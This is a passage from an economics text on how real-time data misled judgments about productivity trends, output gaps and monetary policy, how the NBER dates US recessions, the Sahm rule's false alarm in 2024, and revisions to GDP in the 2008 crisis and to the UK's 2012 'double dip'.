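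He also tried the opposite assumption. When he estimated the equation only on data up to 1973, productivity in 1976 was 3.1 percent below the prediction, but he thought this method was biased toward finding a permanent slowdown. When he allowed the trend to change in 1969, it slowed by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. He could not decide between a constant trend and a small slowdown, so he published projections based on each. He projected that potential output, the amount the economy can produce without pushing up inflation, would grow by 3.9 or 4.05 percent a year, while the Council projected 3.5 percent.

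The Council blamed slow investment and expensive energy. Perry found no clear effect of the capital stock in his equations and cited a calculation by his colleague Arthur Okun that higher energy prices could have lowered productivity by at most 0.2 percent. He expected growth in ordinary output per hour to recover from about 2.0 percent a year in 1970–76 to 2.35 percent in 1976–81 as the workforce matured. The economist Michael Wachter, who discussed the paper, called this view of supply optimistic, "perhaps highly optimistic," but most of his comments concerned the labor force. He doubted Perry's assumption that many discouraged workers would return once jobs became easier to find.

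Productivity did not rebound as Perry had expected. *The Slowdown in Productivity Growth* (Norsworthy, Kunze and Harper, 1979) reported that productivity in private business grew 1 percent a year from 1973 to 1978, a third of its pace from 1948 to 1965. That same year Edward Denison, who had supplied some of Perry's data, published *Accounting for Slower Economic Growth*, in which he treated the slowdown as a fact to explain. Most of the data series in the book ended in 1976, as the economist John Kendrick pointed out, and so did Perry's data. Denison and Perry differed mostly in how they interpreted the same few years, although by 1979 Denison could also see that the rebound had not come.

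### The changing figure for 1973

The estimate of productivity growth for 1973 has changed repeatedly. Anderson and Kliesen traced it through the data published each year from 1974 to 2004. It started at about 3 percent, fell sharply with revisions, then began to rise again in the late 1980s and ended above its first value. The switch to chain weights in 1996 seems to have been especially important. In the latest data they had, productivity growth did not slow in 1973.

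This does not mean that the slowdown was an illusion. A structural break is a difference between averages over many years, and 1973 is only one of the 22 years of slow growth from 1973 to 1994. For many years, the highest and lowest growth rates ever published differ by 2 percentage points or more. If BEA and BLS raised the figure for 1973 by 2 points, average growth for the whole period would rise by

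2 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.09 percentage points a year

while the slowdown itself was about 1.5 points a year. A strong 1973 suggests that the slow period began a year later, and the rest of the period remains slow.

Economists in early 1977 had three years of data after 1973 rather than 22, so an error of 2 points in one year would have changed the average by about 0.7 points. Perry had even fewer years to use, because he had good reasons to leave out 1974.

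Even with data up to 2003, the statistical evidence that the trend had changed was weaker than the averages suggest. Edge and colleagues report a test for a single break in nonfarm productivity growth since the late 1940s. If the trend had never changed, a result as strong as theirs would occur about one time in ten. For a broader measure that includes farming, the figure is about one in a hundred. A test that allows for only one break is also poorly suited to a trend that slowed in the 1970s and sped up in the 1990s.

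### How the misjudgment affected interest rates

Overestimating trend growth can mislead a central bank by making the economy seem to have more room to grow than it does. Economists call the difference between actual and potential output the output gap. A large negative gap suggests that the central bank can cut interest rates without causing inflation. Orphanides argues that US policymakers in the 1970s kept interest rates too low because they believed the negative gap was very large when it was much smaller.

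He tested this with a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 as a guide to monetary policy:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

With the data available in 1999, the Taylor rule gives much higher interest rates for the 1970s than the Federal Reserve set. Taylor had taken a similar result as evidence that his rule would have prevented that decade's inflation. But when Orphanides used only the data published at the time, the rule gave rates close to the actual ones, so a central bank that followed it would have made much the same mistake of setting rates too low.

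Most of the difference came from the output gap. The official estimate was off by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and more than 10 by 1975, enough to lower the recommended interest rate by over 5 points. Up to half of the 1975 error arose because the early data understated actual output. These data made the productivity slowdown easier to see, but they also exaggerated how much spare capacity the economy had.

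The rest of the error came from estimates of potential output. In 1970 the official estimate of its growth was 4.3 percent a year. The Council lowered that estimate in four steps from 1974 onward, to 3 percent by 1979. The Council also assumed at first that unemployment could fall to 4 percent without raising inflation, but CBO later estimated that the lowest such rate at the time was about 6 percent. Under the rule of thumb economists then used, an error of 2 points in this rate meant an error of about 6 points in potential output.

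A lasting error of this size could explain a good deal of inflation. Suppose the true output gap is zero but the central bank believes it is −6 percent. The last term in Taylor's formula then lowers the interest rate by 3 points. Inflation must rise to 8 percent before the middle term adds the 3 points back.

Fed records show policymakers using such estimates. In August 1970 the Fed's policy committee split evenly over whether to cut rates further, with inflation still above 4 percent. One member of the Fed's board argued for a cut because forecasts implied that output would be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential by the following spring, and the committee eased policy. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed for most of the 1970s, later named the productivity slowdown and the rise in sustainable unemployment as two major causes of the inflation. Herbert Stein, who chaired the Council under President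 Richard Nixon, called the belief in 4 percent unemployment the Council's most serious error.

Other economists doubt that policymakers trusted these numbers. At a 2008 conference, Matthew Shapiro said that some people at the Fed had often ignored the estimates, and that Burns used to speak of the "so-called natural rate" of unemployment. Jeremy Rudd replied that people used the Council's figures at the time. He cited a 1978 article in the Federal Reserve's own Bulletin, which treated the slowdown as a one-time loss in the level of productivity, after which growth would return to its old rate (Bordo and Orphanides 2013, *Discussion of "Falling Behind the Curve"*).

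Orphanides's evidence supports each side for different years. Peter Clark, who worked on the official estimates, recalled that researchers disagreed very little about potential output from 1964 to 1974, so there was no obvious reason to distrust the figures in 1970. By 1975 the Council knew its estimates were poor and was working on new ones. During 1976 the Fed kept its interest rate about 2 points higher than Taylor's formula would have given. The formula gives that higher rate if the gap is 4 points smaller, and in January 1977 the Council reduced its estimate of potential output for 1976 by 4 percent. The Fed may well have expected the revision.

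The productivity slowdown also cannot explain how the inflation began. Christina Romer pointed out at the conference that inflation had been rising since 1965, well before most economists think the slowdown started.

### The slowdown of the mid-2000s

The next slowdown began just as forecasters were becoming more optimistic. In the data available in January 2004, productivity had grown by 4.8 percent in 2002 and 4.2 percent in 2003. The average long-run forecast of productivity growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters rose to 2.6 percent that winter, the highest in ten years. As late as 2006, James Kahn and Robert Rich judged the trend to be strong.

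In a chapter of *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*, edited by Lindsey (2015), John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, with Mark Juneau and Bing Wang, dates the end of the boom to about 2003. Business-sector productivity growth then returned to about 1.5 percent a year, roughly its pace before 1995. Growth was similar in the four years before the recession began at the end of 2007 and in the years after.

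This timing matters because the recession provided many plausible explanations for weak growth. Output fell 4.2 percent below its peak and unemployment reached 10 percent. Banks cut lending to innovative firms, and some economists blamed new regulations. All of this came too late to have started the slowdown. Fernald and his coauthors trace the slowdown to industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. They suggest that businesses such as retailers had already made the biggest gains from reorganizing around computers by the early 2000s. Industries tied to the mid-2000s boom, such as construction and finance, also contributed less to productivity growth than before, but the contribution of the other three-quarters of the economy fell more.

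The recession also distorted the productivity figures. When demand falls, firms often keep workers and machines they do not fully need, so measured TFP drops. When demand returns, they can increase production without much hiring, and TFP jumps, as it did in 2009 and 2010. Fernald's adjusted series tries to remove these swings, but it was distorted in a different way, rising temporarily during the recession, possibly because frightened employees worked harder. A study that followed individual tasks at one company found that productivity there rose as the recession began and fell after it ended. According to Fernald and his coauthors, changes in how intensively firms used their workers and equipment no longer had much effect on the figures by 2012 or 2013, about nine years after the slowdown began.

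CBO and other forecasters had lowered their long-run projections by then, but they still disagreed about how much of the economy's weakness was permanent. In *Productivity and potential output before, during, and after the great recession* (2014), Fernald argued that the output gap was narrower than CBO had estimated that year, because productivity had slowed before the crisis. In another chapter of Lindsey's volume, Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth agreed with CBO that most of the cuts to long-run projections corrected earlier overoptimism, and that a smaller part reflected lasting damage from the recession.

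Estimates of potential output could also be too pessimistic. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate doubted the Fed's view of how close the economy was to capacity, and cited the 1970s as a reason for caution with any real-time estimate. A central bank may cause inflation if it overestimates potential output, as in the 1970s, or raise interest rates too soon if it mistakes a long slump for a permanent loss of capacity.

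### Was the slowdown a measurement error?

Some economists have argued that productivity slowdowns are mainly measurement errors. Michael Darby subtitled his paper on the 1970s slowdown, *The U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, "A Case of Statistical Myopia." The argument became more popular in the 2010s, when people were using smartphones and free online services that had hardly existed a decade earlier.

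Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee make this case in Lindsey's volume, pointing out that services such as Google, Skype and Facebook are free to users and so add little to GDP, however much people value them. They also expected another wave of progress to follow the slowdown. Stephen Oliner argues that the official price indexes missed much of the continuing fall in semiconductor prices. Baily and Bosworth think that global supply chains may have made output harder to measure.

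As with the acceleration of the 1990s, measurement error could explain the change in measured growth only if the error grew. If true productivity growth had stayed at 3 percent while measured growth fell from 2.5 to 1 percent, the annual error would have had to rise from half a percentage point to 2 points.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf looked for such an increase in measurement error. They found large errors in the price indexes for computers and related equipment, and some had become worse. But because the United States was making less of this equipment than before, the errors had reduced measured productivity growth more between 1995 and 2004 than they did afterward. Correcting them made the slowdown in labor productivity larger. The three economists also argued that most of the benefit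 of free online services comes in people's leisure time, which makes people better off without showing that businesses have become more productive.

Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago reasoned in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) that if the statistics were missing the benefits of digital technology, countries that made or used more of it should show larger slowdowns. He found no such relationship across dozens of countries. Published estimates of the internet's value to its users also fell far short of the missing output. For measurement error to explain even a modest part of the gap, the digital industries would have had to have grown at several times the official rate.

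These studies allow for some measurement error but suggest it is unlikely to explain most of the slowdown. The cause is less clear. A 2021 article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics dated the slowdown from 2005 and estimated the cumulative loss of output at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker, but still described the slowdown's origins as a mystery.

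## Dating US recessions, 1980 to 2021

Since 1980, it has taken an average of more than seven months for the start of a US recession to become official and more than fifteen months for the end, and much of this delay is deliberate. Recessions ought to be easier to recognize than changes in trend growth, because output and employment fall outright, often within a few months, and most of the relevant data come out monthly.

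### The committee and its method

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit founded in 1920, dates US recessions. No US law defines a recession and no government agency decides when one began, so people treat the NBER's dates as official. The Commerce Department began printing them in a monthly publication in 1961, without endorsing them, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. A committee of academic economists has chosen the dates since 1978. Its members in 2008 and 2020 included Robert Gordon, who was skeptical about computers in the 1990s.

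The committee calls a downturn a recession if the fall in activity is significant, reaches most of the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme result on one of these criteria can partly make up for a weak result on another. To find the month of a peak or trough, the committee looks at six monthly series:

- real personal income, leaving out government transfers such as Social Security
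- payroll employment, from the survey of employers
- employment according to the survey of households
- real consumer spending
- real sales by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers
- industrial production

There are no fixed weights, but the NBER says the committee has relied most on the first two in recent decades. To date the quarter of a turning point, the committee also uses GDP and gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same output by adding up incomes instead of spending.

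The committee wants to use more than one indicator and to consider how far activity fell. It also needs monthly dates and gives GDI as much weight as GDP. It therefore rejects the rule, common among journalists, that a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. GDP is also an unreliable guide to whether an individual quarter was in recession. The economics blog Econbrowser cites a study of 45 quarters that the NBER had classed as recession, and GDP grew at least slightly in 19 of them.

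Revisions to GDP data can also change whether a downturn meets the two-quarter rule, and for 2001 they did so twice. Michaillat (2025) describes these revisions in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*. In January 2002, the data showed no clear sign of a recession. By the end of that year, revised data showed GDP falling for three quarters in a row. By 2008, after more revisions, the data no longer showed even two consecutive quarters of decline.

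Early estimates showed GDP falling in the first two quarters of 2022, but the committee did not announce a recession. Jeffrey Frankel, a former member, wrote in September 2024 that a BEA revision had confirmed there was none.

The two-quarter rule would not save much time either. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) points out that if a recession began in January, the figures for the second falling quarter would not come out until the summer. That delay of about seven months is close to the committee's average.

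### Twelve announcements

The committee has announced six peaks and six troughs.

| Peak | Announced | Months later | Trough | Announced | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 8, 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | Jan. 6, 1982 | 6 | Nov. 1982 | July 8, 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | Apr. 25, 1991 | 9 | Mar. 1991 | Dec. 22, 1992 | 21 |
| Mar. 2001 | Nov. 26, 2001 | 8 | Nov. 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
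| Dec. 2007 | Dec. 1, 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | Sept. 20, 2010 | 15 |
| Feb. 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 | Apr. 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 |
| Average | | 7.3 | Average | | 15.2 |

Michaillat reports an average delay of 6.3 months for peaks because he counts from the first month of the recession, which the NBER defines as the month after the peak.

Most of these recessions were short, so a seven-month delay covered much of their length. The committee announced the 1990 and 2020 peaks after the recessions had ended, the 2001 peak in the month the recession ended, and the January 1980 peak one month before the end. Only the 1982 and 2008 announcements came with several months of recession left. The six recessions lasted 58 months, and 41 of those months had passed or were under way when the committee announced the peaks.

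The committee took even longer to announce troughs. It announced in July 1981 that the 1980 recession had ended a year earlier, the same month the economy reached its next peak. It announced in December 1992 that a recovery had begun in March 1991. Seven weeks before that announcement, President George H. W. Bush had lost an election in which the weak economy was a main issue. Voters had some reason to be pessimistic, since unemployment had kept rising for 15 months after the trough.

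Troughs take longer to date partly because the committee has to be sure that a new downturn would count as a separate recession. It met on April 8, 2010, ten months after what it later identified as the trough. Most indicators had turned up, but it decided to wait in case the upturn was only a pause in a longer decline.

The indicators can also move in different directions for a long time after a recovery begins. The NBER considers a recession over when activity starts to rise, even if it is still far below its old level. Employment often lags behind output. After the 2001 recession, it kept falling until August 2003, a month after the committee announced the recovery.

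### The peak of December 2007

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) came out a week after the end of December 2007, which the committee later chose as the peak. The committee gave March 2001 as the most recent peak. It described its approach as retrospective, saying it waits until activity has fallen far enough that the decline would count as a recession even if a recovery began immediately. It also called real GDP the "single best measure" of economic activity.

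The committee met again on November 28, 2008, and announced the December 2007 peak three days later. NBER's *Determination of the December 2007 Peak in Economic Activity* (2008) describes the data the committee had by then.

| Series | Data available in late 2008 |
|---|---|
| Payroll employment | Peak in December 2007, then a fall every month |
| Employment, household survey | Peak in November 2007, with a brief rise in April 2008 |
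| Real personal income less transfers | Peak in December 2007, slightly lower and uneven until June 2008, then mostly falling |
| Industrial production | Peak in January 2008, 4.7 percent lower by October |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | Peak in June 2008 |
| Real GDP | Slight fall in late 2007, growth in the first two quarters of 2008, slight fall in the third |
| Real GDI | Peak in the third quarter of 2007, two slight falls, a slight rise, then another fall |

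Payrolls gave the clearest signal. They had fallen by 1.2 million in 2008, and the committee called this drop the biggest factor in its decision, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Bonddad Blog's *Recession Began in December 2007* (2008). But the drop was less than 1 percent of all jobs and had built up over ten months.

Output was much less clear. The committee judged that production had been nearly flat from about September 2007 to June 2008. In the summer of 2008, it could have announced a recession only by relying mainly on employment. Even on November 28, GDP had not fallen for two quarters in a row. The latest figure, reported in the Coastal Courier, showed it shrinking at an annual rate of just 0.5 percent in the third quarter, though many economists expected a fall of about 4 percent in the fourth. (BEA later revised GDP for 2008 down.)

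In January 2008 the committee had called GDP the best measure, but by December GDP was the only evidence that did not confirm a recession, and the committee had to set it aside. A formula fixed in January that gave GDP the most weight would probably have delayed the announcement or put the peak in mid-2008. The committee denied that it had shifted toward employment as a general method. It said it had used employment because the data on jobs gave a clear signal while the data on output were mixed.

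### The peak of February 2020

The committee announced the February 2020 peak only four months later, because the drop was too large to be mistaken for noise. Between February and April, unemployment rose from 3.5 to 14.8 percent, in the figures Michaillat uses, and industrial production fell by about 17 percent. In early 2008, by contrast, production had been almost flat for months.

Some of the data were still misleading. The payroll survey counted workers on paid leave as employed, although they were producing nothing. Both employment surveys covered the middle of March and missed the collapse in the second half of the month. The committee instead looked at claims for unemployment benefits, which it normally gives little weight.

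The main uncertainty was how long the downturn would last. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) explains that the committee did not wait to find out because it considered the fall large and widespread enough to call the episode a recession even if it proved brief.

The 2020 recession had ended in April. IndustryWeek noted at the time that the unemployment rate had already dropped by 1.4 percentage points in May. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) confirmed the April trough 15 months later. There was little doubt about the month, since all the committee's indicators pointed to April. The committee had waited until the recovery was long and strong enough for any new downturn to count as a separate recession. The 2020 recession lasted two months and was the shortest on record, compared with six months for the previous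 shortest, in 1980.

### Is the delay worth it?

According to Frankel, critics complain that the committee takes unnecessarily long and that it replaces an objective rule with the judgment of unelected professors.

The committee has not changed any date announced since 1978, whereas the NBER had revised some earlier ones. This is limited evidence that the dates are accurate, because the committee itself decides whether a date was wrong. Griliches argued that economic data can be inaccurate even if they are rarely revised. But outside evidence also supports the committee's dates. Bruce Grimm of BEA concluded in 2005 that its method seemed very robust, and statistical models usually produce similar dates.

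Recent data revisions show how judging the economy too early can go wrong. In early September 2026, real personal income less transfers, one of the committee's two main series, was below its January 2025 level. On September 30, a revised price index put it 1.6 percent above that level, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026). Two months later, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had cut its estimate of growth in industrial production since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points.

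The delay does much less harm because policymakers generally don't wait for the committee. Congress approved tax rebates in February 2008, ten months before the committee announced the recession, and passed a large relief package in March 2020. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2008 that there is often little doubt about a recession well before the announcement, and warned that policymakers who waited for an official declaration might find that the recession was already over. The committee's dates are mainly useful to people who study past recessions, who need accuracy more than speed.

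### Faster methods

In 2008, Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tested whether a formal rule could date recessions sooner than the NBER. Their model assumes that the economy is always in one of two states, expansion or recession, and that average growth differs between them. It uses monthly data on payrolls, income, sales and industrial production to calculate the probability of each state. To see how the model would have performed in real time, they ran it on about 30 years of data as first published. It identified the NBER's turning points without false alarms, and the time it saved was mostly at troughs.

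The next recession followed the same pattern. Econbrowser's *Calling recessions in real time* (2010) reports that its rule would have announced a recession on January 1, 2009, one month after the committee. The rule put the first month of the recession in February 2008, while the committee's date implies January 2008. The rule declares a recession over once the probability of recession has stayed below 20 percent for three months, which happened in time for an announcement in January 2010, eight months before the committee's. Both put the first month of recovery in July 2009.

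The model was also misleading in January 2009, when its latest probabilities suggested that the recession might have ended by October 2008, about eight months before it did.

Other models did worse at the start of that recession. Michaillat describes one based on interest rates, which gave a recession probability of 50 percent in April 2007 but only 0.1 percent in August 2008, just before the worst months of the crisis. Edward Leamer's rules, based on employment, industrial production and unemployment, had not yet signaled a recession in August 2008.

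Michaillat uses only unemployment and job vacancies because they are revised very little. He combines them in 95,832 ways and keeps the combinations that would have detected every past recession without a false alarm. To choose among these, he tests how well different selection methods would have worked in earlier recessions. Each combination has two thresholds. The probability of recession rises above zero when the combination crosses the lower threshold and reaches 100 percent when it crosses the upper one.

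Michaillat simulated how this method would have performed since 1978 using only the data available before each recession. The first warning came an average of 1.2 months after the start of a recession, but certainty took 4.8 months, only 1.5 months less than the committee's announcement. In the second recession of the early 1980s, the method reached certainty five months after the committee's announcement. In 2008, it gave its first warning in April and reached certainty in August, four months before the announcement. The simulation also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Michaillat knew the history when he designed it.

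These results suggest that much of the committee's delay is recognition lag, which better data would not remove. A quick warning is possible, but it is more likely to be a false alarm.

### The Sahm rule and the false alarm of 2024

The best-known quick warning comes from the economist Claudia Sahm. In 2019 she proposed that the government send people money automatically when a recession begins, as Brookings explains. Such a program needs a trigger that works quickly and leaves no room for argument. Sahm's depends only on the unemployment rate:

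Sahm reading = average unemployment rate of the last three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

A reading of 0.5 percentage points or more signals a recession. The rule works because unemployment has usually kept rising once it has risen that much.

In *Has the Recession Started?*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) found that the rule detected the nine recessions from 1960 to 2020 an average of 2.1 months after they began. For the six that the committee has announced, the average calculated from their figures is 1.3 months. BLS publishes the unemployment rate early in the following month, so an observer would have seen the signal slightly later, but in most cases still months before the committee's announcement. However, Sahm chose the threshold when the data already included all but the last of these recessions.

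FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* rose from 0.43 in June 2024 to 0.53 in July. Sahm doubted her own rule, saying that "this time really could be different," as Daniel reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* (2024). The July signal also depended on rounding. Michaillat and Saez calculated that with the unrounded unemployment rate, the reading was 0.49 in July and crossed the threshold only in August, at 0.54.

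Their own rule uses both unemployment and vacancies. It compares the Sahm reading with a similar measure of the fall in vacancies and takes the smaller number. Below 0.3 there is no signal, and above 0.8 a recession is certain. In August 2024 the number was 0.54, so they put the probability of recession at

(0.54 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 48 percent

They thought the recession might have begun as early as March.

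Other data did not show a recession. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) notes that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the second quarter, payrolls were still rising, and real income less transfers was 1.8 percent higher than a year before. About a third of the increase in unemployment came from people entering or returning to the labor force. Most of the rest came from people who had lost jobs, so the labor market had weakened, but the economy as a whole had not begun to shrink.

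No recession followed. If Congress had adopted Sahm's plan, the government would have started sending stimulus payments during an expansion. Michaillat's newer method would also have falsely signaled a recession, with a first warning in October 2023 and a recession probability of 100 percent by July 2024. When he included that episode, he found that no rule of this type based on unemployment alone could identify every recession since 1929 without error.

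### No recession dated since 2020

The trough of April 2020 is still the latest turning point in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*, and Michaillat's list of recessions, updated in October 2026, has no later recession. The quick indicators also showed no sign of recession in late 2026. Michaillat's method gave a recession probability of 0 percent for August, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms on Nov. 24, Fed data show* (2026) reported a Sahm reading of 0.00.

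On December 4, BLS reported that payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in November. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) notes that the average revision between the first and third estimates was 53,000 in 2025, so the November figure could easily be revised to a gain. Even so, job growth had slowed. If the economy peaked in October 2026 and the committee took as long as it has in the past, it would announce the peak between February and October 2027.

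## GDP revisions in the 2008 crisis and in the United Kingdom

The NBER had already announced a recession when BEA published its first GDP estimate for the fourth quarter of 2008, but the recession's depth was still unclear. The estimate showed output falling at an annual rate of 3.8 percent. By December 2025, BEA had revised the fall to 8.5 percent. In the United Kingdom, data published in 2012 showed a recession that later revisions removed, and until 2023 the data did not show that the economy had returned to its pre-pandemic size.

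### What BEA assumed about December 2008

When BEA published its first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP on January 30, 2009, it had full data for some parts of the economy, including consumer spending on goods, most capital equipment, car sales and prices. For foreign trade, construction and many inventories, it had data only for October and November. It listed its guesses for December in the technical note *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Advance)* (2009) and published them next to the actual data four weeks later.

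| Billions of dollars at an annual rate | November, as known in January | December, BEA's assumption | December, data in late February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods exports | 1,166.6 | 1,141.8 | 1,064.7 |
| Goods imports | 1,795.9 | 1,698.6 | 1,683.5 |
| Change in inventories, nondurable manufacturing | −40.7 | −69.6 | −114.9 |
| Change in inventories, wholesale and retail (without vehicles) | −82.3 | −119.9 | −122.5 |
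| Shipments of complete aircraft | 14.3 | 39.6 | 44.5 |

Several of the guesses were good. BEA correctly expected aircraft shipments to rebound after a machinists' strike. The large error was in exports, which had fallen by about 7 percent in November. BEA assumed they would fall only another 2 percent in December, but they fell by almost 9 percent. Assuming that a steep decline will ease is reasonable in most months, but it fails when the economy is still getting worse.

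The missing month was part of the problem, and so was the Census Bureau's revision of its November figure for wholesale and retail inventories, from a decline of $82 billion to one of $116 billion.

Inventories matter because GDP measures production. If a factory sells 100 machines and takes 20 of them from its warehouse, it has produced only 80. In the first estimate, businesses seemed to have added slightly to their inventories while their sales collapsed. Christina Romer, the new chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, pointed this out the same day in *Statement from Christina D. Romer* (2009), noting that final sales, which leave out inventories, had fallen at an annual rate of 5.1 percent. Inventories had therefore reduced the fall in GDP by about 1.3 percentage points. (The inventory figures in the table include the effect of falling prices, which BEA removes when it calculates real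 GDP.)

On February 27, BEA revised its estimate of the fall in GDP to 6.2 percent. According to its release, *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009), businesses had reduced their inventories by $19.9 billion, and inventories had softened the fall by only 0.16 points. The change in the inventory estimate accounts for nearly half of the 2.4-point revision. The rest came from final sales, which BEA now estimated had fallen 6.4 percent, mainly because of weaker exports and consumer spending.

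BEA called the revision large. *Real GDP Declines 6.2 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009) put the average revision between these two estimates at 0.5 percentage points, ignoring sign. But the new figure surprised few economists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GDP shrank at 6.2% rate in late 2008* (2009), most had predicted a fall of 5 to 6 percent before the first estimate came out, so for the four weeks between the two estimates, private forecasts were closer to the later data than the official figure was.

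### Seventeen years of revisions

BEA's third estimate, on March 26, showed a fall of 6.3 percent. The figure then moved in both directions.

| Data as of | 3rd quarter 2008 | 4th quarter 2008 | 1st quarter 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30, 2009 | −0.5 | −3.8 | |
| February 27, 2009 | −0.5 | −6.2 | |
| March 26, 2009 | −0.5 | −6.3 | |
| Late 2009 | −2.7 | −5.4 | −6.4 |
| Early 2011 | −4.0 | −6.8 | −4.9 |
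| July 29, 2011 | −3.7 | −8.9 | −6.7 |
| December 2025 | −2.1 | −8.5 | −4.5 |

All figures are growth in real GDP at an annual rate, in percent. The last row comes from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*.

A comprehensive revision in July 2009 made the fourth quarter of 2008 look milder and the third quarter worse. The largest later change to the fourth quarter came in July 2011, two and a half years after the first estimate, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) added new annual surveys of manufacturers, retailers and service businesses. That revision increased the estimated fall in GDP during the recession from 4.1 to 5.1 percent (BEA 2011). BEA explained that recessions make the surveys behind its early estimates less reliable, because some firms close and others leave some or all of the questions unanswered.

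The 2011 figures showed the worst decline. A year later, Seskin and Holdren (2012) of BEA reported that the decline had been somewhat less steep. Compounding the quarterly rates published in December 2025 gives a total fall in GDP of about 3.8 percent, less than BEA had estimated even before July 2011. The estimate for the fourth quarter of 2008, however, is still almost as bad as it was in 2011.

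### Did the early data make the US stimulus too small?

President Barack Obama signed a $787 billion stimulus package on February 17, 2009, between the first and second estimates. That summer the Center for American Progress (2009), a liberal think tank, wrote that Congress and the administration had relied on data that turned out to be too optimistic. Mother Jones magazine later made a similar argument, citing the writer Ryan Avent, and compared the declines of 0.5 and 3.8 percent reported at the time with the declines of 3.7 and 8.9 percent in the 2011 data.

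The early data understated the fall in output. The economy shrank by about 1.1 percent over the second half of 2008 according to the January 2009 figures, but by about 2.7 percent according to the December 2025 figures. The difference is roughly $230 billion of output a year.

But the House of Representatives passed an $800 billion version of the bill two days before BEA published the 3.8 percent figure, so that figure cannot have determined the bill's original size. Lawmakers also had other evidence. Forecasters expected a worse number, and Romer cited the fall in payrolls and the rise in unemployment in her statement as signs of a severe contraction. The Center for American Progress made its case with revisions to data through the first quarter of 2009, but BEA had not published any GDP figure for that quarter when Obama signed the law.

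The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that accurate data would have strengthened the case for a larger package. Even the forecasts of a 5 to 6 percent fall were well short of 8.5 percent. Congress still might not have passed a larger package. Mother Jones also argued that the stimulus was too small even for what people knew at the time, which suggests that politics, as well as poor data, limited its size.

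### Gross domestic income as a cross-check

BEA also measures output through gross domestic income (GDI), the sum of the wages, profits and other income earned from producing it. Every dollar a buyer spends on output becomes income for someone, so perfect measurements of GDP and GDI would be equal. BEA uses partly different data for the two, and a gap between them means at least one is wrong.

The gap between GDP and GDI was informative in late 2008. In the data the NBER committee used, GDP fell slightly in the fourth quarter of 2007 and then grew, while GDI fell slightly in both that quarter and the next. In the December 2025 data, GDP grew at a rate of 2.5 percent in the fourth quarter of 2007 and shrank at a rate of 1.7 percent in the first quarter of 2008. The committee's GDP data therefore showed the wrong direction of change in both quarters around the December 2007 peak, while its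 GDI data did so only in the first.

GDI was less useful for quickly judging the economy at the end of 2008 because it requires data on profits. BEA published its first estimate of fourth-quarter profits on March 26, 2009, more than five weeks after the stimulus became law. *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Final)* (2009) reported that profits fell 16.5 percent that quarter.

GDI also has errors. BEA estimates wages partly from BLS job counts, and BLS later lowered its count for March 2009 by 0.7 percent. Still, the July 2011 revision lowered average annual GDI growth from late 2007 to early 2011 by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 percentage points for GDP.

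### The British recession that disappeared

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces Britain's GDP figures, reports quarterly growth without converting it to an annual rate, so its figures look about a quarter the size of American ones.

On April 25, 2012, the ONS estimated that GDP had fallen by 0.2 percent in the first quarter, after a fall of 0.3 percent in the last quarter of 2011. Under the two-quarter rule, which British journalists and politicians generally use, this was a recession. It became known as the "double dip" because it came soon after the recession of 2008 and 2009. *GDP fall puts UK back in recession* (Johnstone, 2012) reported that services had grown by 0.1 percent but construction had fallen by 3 percent.

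As in the American case, the ONS had to estimate the last month of the quarter for an important industry, construction, because it had data only for January and February. The trade magazine Building, in *Fall in construction sector output of 3% in first quarter 2012* (2012), reported that output in March would have to be 40 percent higher than in February for construction to have grown over the quarter. If March followed the pattern of earlier years, the ONS expected to lower the construction figure to −4 percent.

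Later data at first showed a deeper fall in construction, which the ONS put at 5.7 percent by early 2013. In June 2013 it cut this figure to 4 percent, which was enough to raise GDP growth in the first quarter of 2012 from −0.1 percent to zero, according to HuffPost UK's *Double-Dip Recession Avoided, According To ONS* (2013). The ONS said this removed "the phenomenon of two consecutive quarters of negative growth," as Russell (2013) reported in *There was no double-dip recession, says ONS*.

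This change had almost no economic meaning. Channel 4's *The sunlounger recovery, not the double dip* compared the old and revised growth figures for three quarters. The old figures were −0.1, −0.1 and −0.4 percent, and the revised ones were −0.1, 0.0 and −0.5 percent, so the total fall was the same. To two decimal places, the revised middle figure was −0.01 percent, so GDP had still fallen in all three quarters.

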